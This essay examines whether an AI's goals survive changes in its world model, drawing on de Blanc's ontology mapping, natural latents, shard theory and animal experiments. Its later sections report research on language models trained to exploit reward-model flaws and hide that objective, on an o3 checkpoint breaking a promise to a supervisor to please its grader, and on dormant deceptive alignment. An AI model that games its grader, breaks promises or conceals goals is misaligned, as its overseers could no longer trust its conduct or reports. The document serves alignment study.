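De Blanc proposes a way to carry a goal over from an old ontology to a new one. In the paper, an ontology consists of a finite set of states and two kinds of prediction. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a matrix $A$ gives the probability of each observation in each state. The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new ontologies.

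The goal is a utility function $U$, which gives every old state a number. A function $\phi$ assigns to each new state $s$ a set of probabilities over the old states $r$. The new utility of $s$ is the average of the old utilities under those probabilities:

$$(U \circ \phi)(s) = \sum_r \phi(r \mid s)\, U(r)$$

Everything then depends on the choice of $\phi$. De Blanc chooses it so that each ontology can simulate the other as well as possible. To predict the result of an action in the new ontology, one can translate the present state into the old ontology, let the old model predict what happens, and translate the result back with a second function, $\phi^{-1}$. The answer should be close to the new model's own prediction, and the same should hold in the other direction. Translated states should also lead to the same observations. In symbols, $\phi$ and $\phi^{-1}$ should minimise

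$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x \phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \phi^{-1})$$

$D(P \,\|\, Q)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, added up over the columns of the two matrices. It is zero when $Q$ gives the same probabilities as $P$, and it grows as $Q$ becomes worse at predicting what $P$ produces. (The paper's printed formula has an extra factor in each observation term, which the sizes of the matrices don't allow, so the version here follows the paper's description in words.)

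A commenter in an online discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, asked why the paper uses this measure, which changes if $P$ and $Q$ are swapped. The asymmetry makes some sense, since the paper treats each model's own predictions as the truth and the translated ones as approximations. But the paper doesn't argue that this measure is better than others, and another might give a different $\phi$ and so a different goal.

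### The corridor

De Blanc tries the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

A computer program searched for $\phi$ by hill climbing, which means making small changes and keeping those that help. In the best result from ten runs, $\phi$ matched the cells like this:

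| New cell | Old cell, with its probability |
|---|---|
| First (left end) | First (1) |
| Second | Second (1) |
| Third | Second (0.503) or third (0.496) |
| Fourth | Third (1) |
| Fifth (right end) | Fourth (1) |

The two ends match, but the new middle cell is divided almost equally between two old ones.

Suppose the agent is at the right end of the new corridor and steps left. In the old ontology, this becomes a move from the right end to the third of four cells. Translating the result back gives the fourth of five cells with probability 0.715 and the third with probability 0.283. The new model predicts the fourth cell with certainty, so the simulation is roughly right.

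The agent's original goal gives the old cells the utilities (0, 0, 0, 1). Combined with $\phi$, it gives the new cells (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), so the agent should still stand at the right end. De Blanc considers this the intuitive answer, but mentions a less plausible alternative, that perhaps the agent should stop one step short of the end because the corridor is longer than expected. That cell is three steps from the left end, as the goal was in the old corridor.

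The paper doesn't discuss a goal in the middle of the corridor, but this reference used the paper's $\phi$ to calculate an example. If the agent wants to stand in the second cell, its old utilities are (0, 1, 0, 0) and its new ones are (0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0). The goal now covers two cells instead of one. The agent still likes the second cell best, but it now values the third about half as much. It would rather be in the third cell for certain than take an even chance of ending up in the second cell or at an end, because 0.503 is slightly more than 0.5.

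In the four-cell corridor, "one step from the left end" and "two steps from the right end" describe the same cell. In the five-cell corridor they describe the second and third cells. Nothing in the old goal favoured either description, and $\phi$ is a compromise between them. Two descriptions of the original goal, "at the right end" and "three steps from the left end", also refer to different cells in the longer corridor. The method can select one of these, partly because the agent sees something distinctive at the right end in both ontologies.

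Translating either end of the corridor into the other ontology and back nearly recovers the original state, as De Blanc observes of states in general. But the new middle cell comes back as itself with a probability of only 0.276, and as each of its neighbours with a probability of about 0.36.

*What's a good ontology?* (2015) takes the message of de Blanc's paper to be that small changes in ontology should lead to utility functions with nearly the same structure. De Blanc requires $\phi$ to meet a similar condition but doesn't prove that goals will survive small changes. The second-cell goal shows that one extra cell can give a goal a partly new object. The corridor is also an easy case, because only the level of detail changes. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016) argues that such changes are just one category among many, and that the problems vary in difficulty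 and need different methods. The warehouse robot has to deal with a new kind of thing, a clerk, as well as finer detail.

### What training does instead

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies. Both corridor models were made by hand, and the agent's possible actions and observations never changed. The search also found several local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves. The search's starting point can therefore affect which $\phi$ it finds, and so the agent's later goal.

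The most important limit on comparing de Blanc's agent to a neural network is that the agent translates its goal on purpose, using an explicit utility function and a procedure for carrying it over. Gradient descent has neither and only makes changes that reduce the loss. If the counter, the crates and the clerk's behaviour always agree in training, the loss is the same whichever of them the robot pursues.

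A sufficiently capable agent might do the translation itself, as Thane Ruthenis predicts in *Goal Alignment Is Robust To the Sharp Left Turn*. An agent that understands its own training would protect its goal from further changes and try to work out what the goal "really means" in new settings. Ruthenis leaves open how it would do so. An earlier step-by-step story, *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency*, follows an agent that wants the coins in a platform game and then escapes into the real world. The agent redescribes a coin in terms of what it finds there, and keeps only a simplified version of the description to save memory. A flawed simplification would distort the goal, so the later goal would depend on the agent's methods as well as on its original goal.

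Ruthenis originally argued that human values had survived the change from prehistoric to modern life. In reply to a commenter, Ruthenis became less confident and said that even two modern people's values would probably develop into different final goals.

Alex Turner, one of the originators of shard theory, thinks that a goal might survive without deliberate translation. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, a network first learns the concept of a diamond from pretraining, and rewards then teach it to approach diamonds. Whenever this concept leads the agent to a diamond, the reward strengthens the concept's influence. Stranger concepts that the network learns later are unlikely to replace the old one, because it already leads the agent to diamonds. Turner calls this "job security". The agent doesn't need an exact definition of a diamond, since it steers towards typical ones. But Turner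 leaves open whether a wish to be near diamonds would still apply if an agent that thought it was a robot discovered that it was running on many servers.

Turner's mechanism would protect a crude concept as well as a good one. As long as the robot is rewarded for keeping the counter high, its concept of the number continues to shape its goal, and its concepts of stock and the clerk may never do so.

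Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, objects in *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* that what an agent's drives become depends heavily on how it resolves conflicts between them. Many people care about others mainly when they are face to face. On reflection, such a person might decide to care just as much about distant people, or might decide that being face to face shouldn't make people matter more. Turner replies that an agent moved mainly by diamonds wouldn't adopt a new goal if it expected this to lead to fewer diamonds. This is a good answer if the agent already knows what counts as a diamond, but the warehouse robot couldn't reject a plan for that kind of reason until it had decided whether it wants fewer crates or a lower number.

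### Natural abstractions

The best argument that the early goal settles the later one is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which says that many different learners in the same environment will arrive at roughly the same concepts. If so, a crude early concept may be close to one that the learner's richer later ontology is bound to contain. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have nearly identified its possible meanings before hearing it. Neural networks also seem to contain many concepts that people can recognise.

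Wentworth and Lorell prove when a concept is guaranteed to carry over. They consider two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a hidden variable $\Lambda$ that an agent uses to explain them. $\Lambda$ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: once $\Lambda$ is known, $X_1$ provides no further information about $X_2$.
- *Redundancy*: either observation alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$.

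The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is approximately a natural latent. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to estimate the temperature accurately, and given the temperature, the detailed state of one chunk gives almost no further information about a distant chunk.

Suppose a second agent makes the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$ but explains the connection between them with a different variable, $\Lambda'$. Since $\Lambda'$ must account for all the information the two observations share, and each observation reveals $\Lambda$, $\Lambda$ can be worked out from $\Lambda'$. So the first agent's concept is present, at least implicitly, in the second agent's model. Wentworth and Lorell also show that only natural latents have this guarantee. The second agent could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ as its variable, so a concept that is sure to carry over must be recoverable from each of them alone.

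An early network may not meet these conditions. The two models have to make the same predictions about the observations, but a network builds a richer ontology largely because its old predictions were wrong. In the corridor, the old model predicts that it takes three steps to get from the left end to the right end, and the new model predicts four. The theorem could still apply to things that both models predict equally well, but natural latents don't always exist. Even when a concept carries over, the theorem doesn't show that the network will keep pursuing it, because the theorem is about concepts, not goals.

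Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation extends this approach to models with many concepts, each explaining a different group of observations. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* explains that two models match exactly only under strict conditions, including that any single observation in a group reveals the concept behind it. If the conditions hold only approximately, information about one concept can leak into neighbouring ones, and the match is looser. A crude early concept might then correspond to a cluster of later concepts instead of just one.

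Even a clear concept can leave decisions to make. Arbital uses diamonds as its example because they seem easy to define as carbon atoms each bonded to four others. But an agent that learns about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14, which is chemically like ordinary carbon but heavier, counts as carbon. Arbital compares this to deciding whether chimpanzees are persons. People can know all the relevant facts about a chimpanzee's brain and still disagree about how much to care about the chimpanzee. Redrawing a category can therefore be a choice about values that better knowledge of the world may not settle.

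A commenter on Arbital attributed the problem to writing the goal into a fixed ontology. The commenter argued that an agent that learned what a programmer is from experience could use the same method to find the programmers again after its model of physics changed. This is a fair point about trained networks, which nobody programs with a definition of crates or clerks. But learning again from the same experience leaves the same gaps. *Implications of automated ontology identification* raises this problem for systems that learn a concept from a limited set of examples. If extending the concept correctly requires understanding human values, and the examples contain only answers to factual questions, it is unclear where the information about values would come from.

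### The counter again

Natural abstractions give some reason to expect that the robot's goal will become one about stock. Suppose, in another of this reference's own examples, that the shelves are full half the time, the counter always shows correctly whether they are full, and the robot can see both. Whether the shelves are full is then a natural latent, so any later model that explains why the counter matches the shelves must contain it.

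The guarantee weakens when the counter makes mistakes. Not knowing whether the shelves are full is one bit of uncertainty, as with a coin toss. The later model's variable could leave up to 0.08 bits of this uncertainty if the counter is wrong 1% of the time, and up to 0.47 bits if it is wrong 10% of the time. The theorem is therefore most useful while the counter and the shelves agree, when it makes no difference which of them the robot's goal is about.

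De Blanc's method is also reasonable, but it would probably give a different answer about what the natural continuation is. If the old ontology has only the states "counter high" and "counter low", the observation terms in the criterion favour matching each new state to the old one with the same reading. The translated goal would still be about the number, and a goal about crates or the clerk would be new.

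In the AXRP interview, Armstrong discusses a system that learns from pictures of smiling people labelled "happy" and unsmiling people labelled "sad". If the system later sees smiling faces labelled "sad", it has to separate the expression from the text. It could also separate many other features, such as parts of the letters, but it learns from the new examples which distinctions matter. In the same way, the robot would learn from a broken display to distinguish the number from the stock, and from a clerk who raised the counter as a favour to distinguish the clerk from both. But the robot can learn that two things can vary separately without learning which of them to pursue.

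The early goal narrows the possibilities for the later one. Armstrong believes that a system with a good model of the world would find it much easier to connect videos of happy people to real human happiness than to stock prices or the moons of Jupiter, though he hasn't proved it. Likewise, crates and the clerk are much more natural candidates for the robot's later goal than the weather is. The robot could also value both, and more of one need not mean less of the other.

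The interviewer, Daniel Filan, raises the case of someone who wants a high bank balance. One could extend this to wanting a high balance until some arbitrary date and a low one afterwards. Armstrong would ignore such reversals unless the person's behaviour suggested one, and would ask what the person wants the money for. This is good advice for interpreting people, because they usually have other values that explain why they want money. But the early robot has no further purpose for keeping the counter high, so it may have no other values to consult.

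Later training could then decide which later goal forms. Suppose two copies of the early robot go to different warehouses. In one, the counter often sticks and reward depends on the crates. In the other, the clerk often raises the counter for robots that keep the aisles clear, and reward depends on what the clerk enters. Gradient descent would tend to push the first copy towards a goal about stock and the second towards a goal about pleasing the clerk, although both started with the same weights and early goal.

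## Whether a goal can take up concepts learned after it

The two warehouse robots needed further rewards before their early goal became one about crates or about the clerk. Other goals seem to take up new knowledge without further reward. In one experiment, rats that needed salt for the first time went straight to a metal lever they had always avoided because a disgustingly salty taste followed it. In another, copies of a language model kept or broke a promise depending on what they had read about the program that graded them. These learners already had a target and connected new knowledge to it, so the experiments can help show what a learner must represent before it can have that target.

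### Why a genome can't simply look up a concept

A genome has to provide for an animal's drives before the animal has learned anything. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that this limits what the drives can be about.

Suppose developers want an AI to value trees. They expect it to learn the concept of a tree during training, but they can't predict which weights will encode it, or how. So they can't write a program in advance that reads the AI's activations to find how many trees it thinks there are. Turner thinks the same problem applies to the genome and the brain. Human concepts are probably in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, whose connections probably start out random. The concept of death won't form in a predictable place, so the genome can't specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and triggers fear.

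The same reasoning applies to thoughts about one's family, seeking power or being cheated. It doesn't apply to direct sensations, because the nerve cells that carry signals from the eye are in predictable places. The genome could connect those cells to a simple detector for cute faces that triggers reward. Turner concludes that people inherit fairly simple reward circuits and ways of learning, and that more abstract values develop from these through experience. If that is right, even evolution couldn't give people goals about things they didn't yet represent, which supports the view that a concept must form before any goal that refers to it.

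Turner argues against the idea that concepts form in similar positions relative to each other, which would let the genome specify the concept of a person by its distance from the areas that detect shapes. Turner says that people who are blind from birth have a very different arrangement of brain areas. A circuit connected to the usual position would miss the concept, yet blind people care about others as much as anyone. A commenter found this inconclusive because neuroscientists know little about how the brain's physical layout relates to the computations it performs.

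### Locating a concept with stored examples

Another commenter replied that the genome doesn't need to encode where a concept will form. In a deliberately crude example, the genome stores a handful of pictures of trees. Once the brain has developed, some mechanism runs the pictures through it and connects the drive to whichever neuron responds most strongly. A real genome would have to store something more compact than pictures. The examples would only have to distinguish the right concept from the others in the brain, not define it exactly.

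If this works, a drive can exist before the concept it will be about. The stored examples would act as a description, so the goal would specify its object by role, and the brain would supply that object later.

A rough calculation shows how well a few examples can single out a concept. If a brain had a million internal variables, each either active or inactive for any given picture, and those unrelated to trees responded at random, about 1,000 of them would match ten stored yes-or-no examples by chance, but only about one would match twenty. Real concepts are harder to separate because they don't respond at random. A variable for tall plants would agree with the variable for trees on nearly every picture, so the examples would have to include cases where the two differ, such as a sunflower.

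Death is harder to pick out than trees because no picture shows it. The commenter suggested picking it out as something that follows serious illness and pain, resembles dreamless sleep, and leaves the dead unable to affect anything. Turner replied that many of these concepts are just as inaccessible to the genome, but accepted that a genome could contain such machinery in principle. Turner compared the suggestion to AI alignment proposals that sound plausible and then fail when tried, and put the chance that schemes like this explain a significant part of human mental life at about 4–8%, later lowering a similar estimate to 3%.

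A third participant said that children often have to be told that death is bad and isn't just a long sleep. If an aversion to death existed before the concept, children should have it as soon as they understand what death is. People might instead fear death because it would prevent everything else they want. The first commenter conceded that the fear of death could come from other fears, but thought that stored examples might anchor some of those. The observation about children is anecdotal, but it is the only point in the exchange that distinguishes a drive that exists before its concept from one learned afterwards.

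Other commenters thought the search was unnecessary. Animals sought food and avoided danger long before they had a cortex, using older circuits that regulate the body. The newer parts of the brain learn partly by predicting the body's signals, so new concepts become connected to the older circuits as they form. Thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon, for example, sets off the bodily reactions of fear. Turner expected some of this to happen but asked for evidence that it gives the genome access to abstract concepts.

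### Imprinting in chicks

A crude inherited detector might also stand in for a concept until the brain learns a better one. The usual example is filial imprinting, which makes a duckling follow the first large moving thing it sees. Experiments on domestic chicks show that the inherited part is more specific than a movement detector.

*Newborn chicks show inherited variability in early social predispositions for hen-like stimuli* reports a test in which chicks of three breeds could approach either a stuffed hen or a scrambled one. In the first five minutes of their visual experience, the chicks preferred the intact hen, and the breeds did not differ significantly until later in the test. According to *Naïve Chicks Prefer Hollow Objects*, the stuffed hen attracts chicks because of the arrangement of its face. Inexperienced chicks also prefer the natural movement of a hen, or even of a cat,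 to the stiff rotation of a hen.

Chicks also learn quickly. According to *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting*, they can learn to prefer a conspicuous object after seeing it for as little as 15 minutes. The object can be a plastic cylinder or a display on a computer monitor, though the preference is stronger for objects that chicks already tend to approach.

An experiment in *The power of innate* (Cherepov, Tiunova and Anokhin, 2022) shows the influence of both inherited attraction and learning. Some chicks were trained with a rotating stuffed jungle fowl and others with a rotating, illuminated red box. Throughout training, the first group approached the fowl more than the second group approached the box. But *c-fos*, a gene associated with changes in brain connections, was more active in the chicks that imprinted on the box. The box may have required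 more learning because chicks have less inherited attraction to it, although gene activity is only an indirect measure of learning.

Brain lesions separate the inherited part from the learned part more clearly. *Visual Imprinting in Birds*, a review, describes experiments in which researchers destroyed a forebrain region critical for imprinting. The lesions largely eliminated learned preferences for artificial objects such as a coloured box or cylinder, but chicks trained with a stuffed jungle fowl kept some of their preference for it. Researchers then took the stuffed fowl apart and presented the pieces in different arrangements. They traced the unlearned attraction to the head and neck, and later to the arrangement of the eyes and mouth.

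A chick hatches with a tendency to approach things that look and move in certain ways, and a mechanism that attaches it to a conspicuous object it sees early in life. It has to learn what that object looks like, and its tendency to follow takes up this later representation, such as the appearance of one particular hen.

But the same mechanism can attach the chick to a red box, so this isn't good evidence that the chick had a goal about its mother before it could recognise her. Turner also pointed out that imprinting depends on things already accessible to the genome through the senses, so it doesn't show a drive finding an abstract concept. The learned preference also doesn't completely replace the inherited detector, since some attraction to the fowl remained after the lesions.

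### Rats that had never needed salt

The salt experiment is a stronger case, because the animals' behaviour reversed before they could learn from the new situation. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, used rats that had never been short of sodium. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and a tube then delivered a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. The rats gaped in disgust. A second lever, on the opposite wall and with a different sound, preceded a sugar solution, while nothing followed a third. The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

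After at least 50 pairings of lever and taste, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the brain signals of sodium deficiency. The next day, they presented the levers without any solution. This was crucial because it kept the rats from discovering that salt now tasted good.

The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, and within a few seconds were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any previous day, and after its first appearance they all stayed within 8 cm of it. Their response to the sugar lever didn't change significantly, and they still showed almost no interest in the third lever, so the deficiency had not simply made levers in general more attractive. Robinson and Berridge allow that earlier experience with the sugar lever may have helped the rats treat a lever as attractive.

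The rats didn't taste the strong solution again until later that day. When they did, they showed signs of pleasure, such as sticking out their tongues, about 40 times as often as on any earlier day. With free access overnight to a weaker solution, they drank 20.67 ml, compared with 2.67 ml in their normal state. When their sodium had returned to normal, they partly lost their attraction to the lever, although they hadn't tasted the strong solution in the meantime. Judging by the statistics, the sample was only about a dozen rats, but the change was large and appeared in essentially all of them.

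The rats had learned that the lever predicts a very salty taste. They had never lacked sodium, so they hadn't learned that salt is worth having in that condition, and their genome must have supplied that rule. The lever alone didn't produce the attraction. In separate rats, Robinson and Berridge measured a protein that marks recently active neurons. In part of the nucleus accumbens, a brain area involved in motivation, the protein rose by 1,700% when the lever and the deficiency occurred together. The deficiency alone produced smaller increases in fewer areas.

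*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (Byrnes, 2024) proposes a mechanism in which parts of the brain that learn from experience send predictions, such as one that salt is about to arrive, to the hypothalamus and brainstem. Inherited circuits there turn the salt prediction into aversion when the body has enough salt and into attraction when it doesn't. These circuits receive the prediction at a fixed place and contain no information about levers. Learning determines what triggers the prediction.

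This would solve the genome's problem without any search for a concept. The brain can represent the lever anywhere, as long as that representation comes to affect the prediction of salt. A drive can therefore use a concept that the animal learned long after the genome specified the drive. But the lever matters to the rat only as a sign of salt, which the rat can taste without first learning a concept of it.

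### When an animal doesn't use what it knows

In another experiment, by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine and described by Byrnes, rats failed to apply their knowledge to a new need. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and to pull a chain for food pellets. When the experimenters later tested them thirsty, with the lever and chain disconnected, the rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Other rats, which had previously drunk the sugar water while thirsty, pressed the lever much more. Apparently the rats needed not only to know that the lever brought a drink but also to have experienced how good the drink was when they were thirsty.

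Timing could explain the difference. In the salt experiment, the lever stayed out for eight seconds and the salt arrived the moment it retracted. The thirsty rats had to press the lever, walk to the dispenser and open a flap. Byrnes suggests that specific bodily predictions, such as "salt is coming", fade quickly when there is a delay or several steps before the outcome. A more general prediction that things are going well can cover a longer gap, but it depends on past experience.

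Some rats from the same line of research fit this explanation. They were trained to work for food while hungry, then tested when full. They still pressed the lever often but seldom went on to open the flap. Being full affected the step just before the food, but not the earlier one. So an animal can have a drive and the knowledge needed to satisfy it, and still fail to connect them.

### Learning about flaws in reward models

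Language models have no inherited sense of taste, but they learn concepts in pretraining, and later training can connect their actions to those concepts. Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes a model that researchers deliberately trained to pursue a concealed goal. They invented 52 flaws in the reward models that score answers during training. One was a higher score for any recipe that contains chocolate, even one for an omelette.

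The researchers first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, on invented documents that presented the flaws as real. This training alone did not make the model exploit them. The researchers then trained it to exploit 47 of the 52 flaws and to hide why it did so. The model went on to exploit the other five, and also new flaws that the researchers introduced only during testing.

The invented flaws had nothing in common except that, according to the documents, they all led to high scores. Anthropic therefore concludes that the model had learned to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly. The model's internal activity supports this, because variables associated with flaws in reward models were active while it wrote a recipe with chocolate in it. The researchers switched those variables on and off and found that the variables helped cause the model to include chocolate.

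The goal extended to the five flaws left out of the second stage, but this is weak evidence that a goal can take up concepts learned after it, because the model had read about those flaws before the researchers trained it to exploit anything. The flaws introduced during testing are more relevant, since the model learned of them after the goal had formed.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) measured how a model responds to such flaws in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They showed the model several news articles, one of which revealed that reward models prefer some feature, such as bullet points. They then asked about an unrelated article and checked whether the answer had that feature. As a control, they attributed the same preference to someone else, such as a mathematician or an academic reviewer. For the Haiku model, the gap between the results for reward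 models and for the other sources grew by 11 percentage points over training. In their own version, based on the open model Llama 3.3 70B, the gap grew only slightly, and the margins of error largely overlapped.

The Llama model learned to exploit flaws that had been left out of its training under one of the two methods that Sheshadri and colleagues compared. When it learned from pairs of answers, one of which exploited more flaws than the other, it then exploited all five of the left-out flaws more often. When it only imitated the answers that exploited the most flaws, it exploited the left-out flaws less often than before this training. The experimenters had tried to remove every example to which those five flaws were relevant, and they suspect that they missed some in which the model could have exploited one but didn't. Imitating these would have taught it not to exploit those flaws.

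The procedure may also have favoured a general goal. To obtain high-scoring answers, Sheshadri and colleagues told the model to maximise the reward model's score and let it plan how to do so. They removed the instruction and the plan before training on the answers, but the answers still came from a model that was already reasoning about reward models, and training may have strengthened that reasoning along with the behaviour.

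In the finished model, one internal variable was active when the model exploited quite different flaws, for example by adding film recommendations or unnecessary decimal places. It was also active on the documents about reward models. The variable already existed in the original Llama model, where it was active mostly on technical text, including text about machine learning. The new goal thus seems to rely on a variable that existed before it.

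### Changing what a model believes about its grader

As long as a grader rewards the behaviour developers intend, a model that tries to satisfy the grader behaves the same as one that tries to do what its developers intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They used checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training.

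To change a checkpoint's belief, the experimenters trained it further on invented memos, news articles, academic papers and other documents that took some claim for granted. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed a model acting accordingly, because the checkpoint could then have imitated that model. The experimenters did not put the claim in the prompt, where the checkpoint might disbelieve it or recognise a test.

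Changing one belief at a time didn't work. Suppose a model learns that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the Python programming language, and begins to write them. It may be trying to get a high score, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. Højmark and colleagues therefore gave each copy of a model two opposed beliefs. One copy learned that the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops, while another copy learned the reverse. They then calculated

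$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $R$ is how often a copy shows a feature $f$, such as comprehensions. The subscripts show whether the grader, $G$, and the other party, $D$, each prefer $f$ or its opposite, $\neg f$. The result is positive if the model follows the grader's preference over the other party's, negative if it does the reverse, and zero if it ignores both or gives them equal weight.

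They checked the method on versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party in most tests, except that the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four kinds of coding task.

In one of the tests on o3, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could then complete its task only by breaking the promise. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other had learned that the grader rewards honesty while the leadership wants the task completed. The copies broke the promise at these rates:

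| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that followed the leadership would have broken its promise more often in the second condition. The late checkpoint broke it less often, and it often made this choice explicit in its written reasoning. Believing that the grader rewards completion multiplied the late checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise by about 68, compared with about 2 for the early checkpoint. The late checkpoint also showed a much larger difference than the early one in a second test, in which a model could avoid trouble by falsifying a report to regulators.

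The promise-breaking rates from before the copies read the documents make the results harder to interpret. The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise about as often as it later did when it believed that the grader rewards completion. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking to well below its original level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made both copies more honest. Comparing the two copies largely controls for this, because both read about honesty and differed in who was supposed to want it.

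Experiments on programming style count against the possibility that the later checkpoint simply absorbed the documents better. Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies of each of four checkpoints, covering three matters of style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law. As reinforcement learning continued, the grader gained influence relative to the other parties. Better absorption should also have changed the balance among those other parties, but that balance changed much less. The grader's gain was clear in two of the four main coding tests but mixed in the others, and all the evidence comes from a single training run.

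### New facts about a familiar grader

In the o3 experiments, reinforcement learning had already shaped each checkpoint's tendencies before it read the documents, and it received no reward afterwards. The late checkpoint still changed its behaviour to suit what the grader now supposedly rewarded. A target like "whatever the grader rewards" can therefore acquire new content after it has formed, much as the view of goals by role predicts.

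But the documents mostly supplied new facts in familiar terms, such as honesty, promises and quotation marks. A preliminary experiment came closer to supplying something new. Højmark and colleagues took the model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership and taught it that European law requires comprehensions, under an invented "Digital Code Clarity Act". The model inferred that the leadership must support European law, and started to write comprehensions. The experimenters took this as a reason to use opposed beliefs. But like the rat's lever, the law mattered because of what the model connected it to, so the result also shows that a target can take up something the model has only just been taught about, if the model can infer a connection.

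Both inferences require a concept of the party whose wishes the model is trying to satisfy. Højmark and colleagues chose the grader, users and developer partly because they expect any capable model to represent them. They acknowledge that if a model's own concept of a grader differed greatly from the one in the documents, changes in its behaviour might be just noise.

Even the early checkpoint appears to have had the concept of a grader. In tests where models could serve the grader instead of the user, the early and late checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. But the early checkpoint was far less sensitive to the documents about honesty. That would be expected if the concept came first and gained influence over behaviour as training continued. The evidence isn't conclusive, because earlier work on the same run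 found that reasoning about graders increased during training, so the concept may still have been developing.

Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's findings on a newer model, Claude Fable 5, and these give more support to joint growth. Probes showed that the model represents environments differently depending on how easy they are to exploit. Both this distinction and the model's unstated reasoning about graders became stronger over training. When the researchers weakened its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. But a pretrained model has read about graders before it receives its first reward, so neither model can show what happens when the concept is missing altogether.

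An agent that learns from reward alone could be in that position. Suppose it has come to pursue coins and only later learns that a grader hands them out. It could then start trying to please the grader as a means to coins, just as the rats approached the lever, without any change to its original target. It would still side with the grader in the test with opposed beliefs, and Højmark and colleagues would count it as seeking reward. They deliberately use that label whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

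## How a dormant goal could be told apart from a new one

An agent that starts to please its grader in order to get coins has found a new way to pursue a goal it already had. Someone might still say that it had a dormant goal of pleasing graders all along. Whether this is true depends on which of at least three conditions "dormant" describes.

### Three meanings of "dormant"

A goal may be complete and lack only an opportunity. A robot that wants the warehouse clerk's approval keeps that goal on a night when no clerk is on duty. An experimenter can test for such a goal by supplying the opportunity without further training. If the clerk comes in and the robot immediately does what the clerk likes, the goal was already there. To recognise the opportunity, the robot must have a concept of the clerk, or at least the concepts in a description such as "whoever works the counter".

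The gold-coin story in *Scheming AIs* only partly fits this meaning. The goal of getting coins over all time needs no further change, and the model knows what coins are. But the model can't aim to get through training unmodified until it knows about training, so that aim is new when it appears.

"Dormant" can also mean that the network has a proxy that will reliably develop into the later goal. A goal can be dormant in this sense before the network has the concept the goal refers to. However, the warehouse robot's goal can develop in different directions under different rewards, so anyone who calls a goal dormant in this way has to specify the later training. If that training would produce the same goal in any network, the early proxy contributed nothing to it.

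A commenter on Ngo's *Value systematization* described one way a goal might develop without the concept it refers to. If a network learns to plan before it can represent what training rewards, training might give it a general drive to work out what its existing habits are for, and then to pursue that purpose. The commenter still found this plausible but had come to prefer a simpler explanation of how values become more general.

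Finally, "dormant goal" may be only a label that people apply afterwards to whatever came first. If a model that stockpiles resources later seeks power, they call the stockpiling dormant power-seeking, but they could have called it dormant miserliness if the model had become miserly instead. Used this way, the term doesn't require the early network to have any particular concept, and it predicts nothing because it can't turn out to be wrong.

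Ngo discusses a possible case that is harder to classify, in which a model's values shift only when it meets unfamiliar situations, perhaps long after training. Ngo compares this to a politician who promises to govern well but thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning. One might call this "latent" deceptive alignment, but Ngo prefers to say that the model starts off mostly aligned and may then become more misaligned through systematisation.

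Ngo's description is better if the model could have reached various conclusions, depending on what it encountered. If almost any chance to reflect would lead it to the same bad conclusion, "latent" is a fair word, because the weights already make that outcome very likely. Either way, an auditor who searched the early model for a hidden goal might find nothing. It would be more useful to give the model unfamiliar situations and see what it concludes.

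The moment of change could also be hard to detect. As Ngo points out, a model might keep behaving well after its values shift, but for a different reason. Its ordinary behaviour wouldn't reveal the shift, although changing its beliefs might, as in the experiments on o3.

### Dating a concept

A network can't have a complete but dormant goal before it has the concepts the goal refers to, so it helps to know when those concepts form. Researchers can train a new probe at every checkpoint, as in the Sokoban experiments, but only for concepts they thought to look for. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) used a crosscoder, which finds features without researchers specifying them in advance. It learns a single list of features for many checkpoints at once and represents each feature with a separate vector in each checkpoint's activation space. If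 a feature is absent from a checkpoint, its vector there shrinks to almost nothing, so the vector's length shows when the feature appears.

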